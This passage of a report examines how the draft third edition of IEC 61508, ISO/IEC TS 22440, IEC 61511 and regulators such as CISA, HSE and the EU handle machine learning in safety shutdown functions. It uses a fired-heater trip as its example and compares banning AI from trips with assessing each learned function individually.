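Some of the more concrete changes are in parts of the third edition that do not mention AI. Part 3 covers both the software inside a safety system and the software used to develop it, and a new Annex H sets requirements for "off-line support tools". A language model that drafts the heater's trip logic appears to be such a tool.

According to the draft's table of contents, Annex H makes developers classify a tool by how they use it, plan its use and keep evidence that justifies their confidence in it. Part 4 defines verification of a tool's output as direct if it does not depend on any other software tool, and indirect if it does. An engineer who checks the drafted logic by hand against the tube manufacturer's data verifies it directly. Checking it with a second language model is indirect verification, and the two models may make the same mistake.

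Part 3 also incorporates an earlier specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two highest grades of systematic capability. Systematic capability measures confidence that an element is free enough of built-in faults, and the new edition separates it more clearly from the SIL that a function needs. The rules on reuse could matter for the mathematical libraries that run a neural network, since few developers will write their own.

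The final version of Part 1 has more detailed requirements for people's competence and new requirements for the independence of those who verify, validate and assess a system. If data specialists train a model for a safety function, the company will have to consider whether they understand functional safety and who else checks their work.

Part 3 also has a new annex on "data driven systems". Its headings concern systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, such as alarm limits, so the annex does not seem to cover training a model on data.

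### The vote that closed in November 2026

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November. Genorma lists Part 1 at the stage "close of voting" but gives no result. In this vote, national committees can only approve or reject a text, apart from editorial corrections, so if they approved it, IEC will publish the wording they voted on.

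The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. Its timetable is not fully reliable, because it lists the draft for vote as due in early 2026, a year after IEC actually circulated it. But a few months between the final vote and publication would be normal.

The summaries that accompany the final texts show some of what changed after the 2025 drafts. The scope of Part 1 still includes a clarification on AI and software technology classes, but the summary does not reproduce it, so it is unclear whether class II still depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440. The 2025 draft of Part 3 began its list of changes by stating that requirements on AI were limited to references in the scope. IEC (2026) lists ten changes in the final text of Part 3, and none mentions AI. The committee may have removed the contradictory scope item, or only shortened the list.

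The old entry on fault correction is also unresolved. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the entry was under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. The only changes IEC (2026) lists for Part 7, which describes the techniques, are a revised annex on software proven in use and the transfer of two other annexes. Readers can check row 5 of Table A.2 in the new edition, because the 2025 draft kept the original numbering and marked deleted techniques "Not Used".

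The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains current until IEC publishes the third edition. A supplier that advertises a machine-learning device as compliant with the third edition is relying on a text that buyers cannot yet obtain.

### The three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply what Class II software will need beyond IEC 61508. In a joint working group, AI specialists are writing the series with functional safety specialists from the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

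| Part | Contents | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | German project begun on 26 February 2025 |
| 2 | Guidance | New work item proposal |
| 3 | Examples of application | Comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026 |

Like ISO/IEC TR 5469, all three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional protection for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. DIN's entry for Part 1 adds AI used to verify safety functions, so the series would also apply to a model that tests trip logic written by someone else.

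Part 1 will set requirements for properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, for use with the relevant functional safety standard. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 will give guidance on the same topics. It will apply to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, and will include details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. BSI describes Part 3 in nearly the same words, except that it will consist of examples. A worked example from a process plant would be especially useful in Part 3, because both examples in ISO/IEC TR 5469 use cameras.

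ISO/IEC registered Part 3 as a project in May 2024, and it took almost two years to get through the committee draft stage. Part 1 matters more, because the draft third edition relies on its requirements. If IEC publishes the third edition first, a company with a class II model will be told to combine it with requirements that are not yet final. The company could work from ISO/IEC TR 5469 in the meantime, but that document contains no requirements and does not link its methods to SILs.

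### IEC 61511 has not followed yet

The IEC 61511 collection that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment, and no document in the collection is newer than 2020. The separation clauses therefore still apply, and they don't distinguish between conventional and learning controllers.

The same subcommittee is responsible for IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, so the new classes could eventually appear in the process standard. Kenexis has discussed changes it expects in the next edition, such as a weaker rule on manual shutdown, but these changes were not about AI.

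The third edition of IEC 61508 may affect process plants first through suppliers of devices such as safety logic solvers and gas detectors that use machine learning. Before relying on a new certificate, a refinery should check which edition its contracts and the other standards it follows cite. If they cite the 2010 edition by date, that edition still applies even after IEC replaces it.

### What regulators and agencies allow

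The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies comes closest to a prohibition. It says that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. For the heater, this advises against letting a language model decide whether to close the fuel valves, but not against using one to help an operator find the cause of an alarm. It is less clear how far the advice applies to a small neural network with fixed parameters. The guidance is not binding and comes mainly from cyber security agencies, but a company that ignored it would struggle to defend that decision after an accident.

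Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) relies on general law, under which it expects companies to assess the risks, including cyber attacks, of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach does not forbid a trip based on machine learning or explain how to justify one. Since HSE inspectors treat IEC 61511 as good practice, a company that departs from it would probably have to show that its alternative is at least as safe.

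The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper in 2024 that offers principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use but sets no new requirements. IEC (2023) surveyed existing and potential uses of AI in nuclear facilities and proposed a structure for a future series of standards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes IEC 60880, the standard for the most important nuclear safety software, as banning AI at high SILs. This description is only approximate because nuclear plants classify functions by safety category rather than SIL, but it suggests that a machine-learned reactor trip would face more resistance than a machine-learned heater trip.

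The European Union's binding rules depend on the kind of equipment. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Manufacturers must involve an independent body in certifying these components. A camera that stops a machine when someone comes too close could fall under this rule. A fired heater usually would not count as machinery because it has no driven moving parts, but a compressor in the same plant would. The wording also leaves it open to dispute whether the rule covers a model that learned from data but no longer changes in service.

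The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For critical infrastructure, providers can generally check their own compliance, whereas the Machinery Regulation involves an outside body in the check. The Act's high-risk categories don't include oil refining or chemical production, so these duties might not apply to the heater's learned trip, though they would apply to a similar function in a gas supply network.

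An amendment to the AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

| Source | Forbids or advises against | Allows | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Language models making safety decisions | AI in other roles, with human oversight | Small fixed networks in a trip |
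| HSE | Nothing specific to AI | Uses whose risks the company has reduced far enough | What evidence is enough |
| Three nuclear regulators | No general ban | Proposals justified under existing nuclear rules | How to demonstrate reliability |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Self-evolving safety components without independent assessment | The same components after assessment | Models that no longer learn |
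| EU AI Act | High-risk systems that do not meet its duties | High-risk systems that do | Most refineries and chemical plants |

None of these positions specifies how many tests or real demands a learned shutdown function must handle successfully. They set out who must assess the function and under which law, and leave the technical question to standards.

### The argument for excluding AI from shutdown functions

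A shutdown function has to work when the company's understanding of the process has already failed in some way, which is a good reason to make it simple enough for people to understand completely. In discussing the restrictions in IEC 61508, *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* relates simplicity to observability-in-depth, a principle that aims to avoid a false sense of safety caused by missing information. A neural network could easily create that false sense if it has passed every test so far but nobody can inspect its reasoning.

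A trained model lacks several of the properties in Table C.2, and the heater has too few real demands for experience to make up for this. Lundteigen adds that unexpected behaviour by a safety system can confuse people and make a dangerous situation worse.

Excluding AI from the heater's low-flow trip would have almost no drawback, because comparing one reading with a limit already works. A clear rule is also easier to enforce than a judgement about evidence. An assessor can see that a trip contains a neural network, but may not have the skills or time to find a gap in its training data.

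CISA and its partner agencies take this position on AI such as large language models, though their guidance does not clearly extend it to every learned function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* reports the reasons behind the restrictions in IEC 61508 but does not argue for keeping them. Lundteigen gives many of the reasons for exclusion but does not support a permanent ban. The chapter notes that training might let a system handle more situations than its designers first encountered, and points to ISO/IEC TR 5469 as a possible way forward.

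Excluding AI is hardest to defend where a conventional function detects the hazard poorly or not at all. Banning the learned ultrasonic detector, for example, would avoid a model that sometimes fails but leave distant leaks in noisy areas undetected. "AI" is also a poor boundary for a rule, because engineers can check some fitted formulas completely, while people can write conventional programs that nobody fully understands.

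### The argument for assessing each function

Safety standards use simple rules to determine a SIL and then prescribe measures against software faults for that level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, argues that this approach hardly works for machine learning. It proposes that developers instead choose measures for the particular application and present an assurance case, a structured argument that those measures are sufficient.

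The researchers are mainly concerned with mobile robots and other autonomous machines, which often cannot recognise danger without machine learning. Excluding learned functions can leave these machines without a suitable safety function. The researchers discussed the proposal with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies as a first test of whether it seemed feasible and useful. These discussions do not show that assessors would judge real systems consistently.

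Braband and Schäbe also want individual assessment, but they would keep the SIL. In their view, the hazard analysis can treat any control system as a black box, so a learned function needs the same SIL as a conventional one doing the same job. They would change how assessors check the learned function, by treating the model's errors as statistical and giving them part of the failure budget that normally covers random hardware failures.

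Their example sorts objects into two groups by a single number, and the same calculation works for the heater. Suppose a tube has reached 600°C and the trip acts when the network's estimate exceeds 560°C. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 15°C, the probability of a miss is:

P(miss) = Φ(−40 / 15) = 0.0038

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here gives the chance that an estimate is at least 40°C too low. Adding the 0.0044 for the trip's hardware gives a total of 0.0082, which is within SIL 2. But with a standard deviation of 16°C, the probability of a miss rises to 0.0062 and the total to 0.0106, which is outside SIL 2. Engineers would need measurements from roughly 300 overheating events to distinguish a standard deviation of 15°C from one of 16°C with reasonable confidence.

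The calculation also depends on the shape of the distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, which somebody would have to justify in practice. They illustrate the danger with four well-known data sets whose summary statistics are nearly identical, so an assessor who saw only those statistics would approve all four. Plotting the data shows that a straight line describes only one set well. Another follows a curve, and in the other two a single unusual point distorts the result.

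For this reason they want developers to disclose the model, so that assessors can compare it with physical theory and check whether the training data are representative. Relying on experience alone would take too long. They put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years for a single device. The 3/T rule would give only a tenth of their SIL 1 figure. A fleet of 1,000 devices could reach the SIL 1 figure in about four months, but only if they all ran the same model in similar conditions.

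In 2020, Braband and Schäbe knew of no published complete safety argument for any AI application. The SMIRK pedestrian braking system now has one, though only for a simulated car. Individual assessment therefore has a plausible method but very few worked examples. A weak argument could pass if the assessor lacks the skills to challenge it.

The 2025 draft of Part 1 combines the two approaches. It leaves class III out and allows class II to be assessed under additional requirements. The choice of class therefore determines whether a system can be assessed under the draft, so a supplier that wants to sell a machine-learned trip has an incentive to call it class II.
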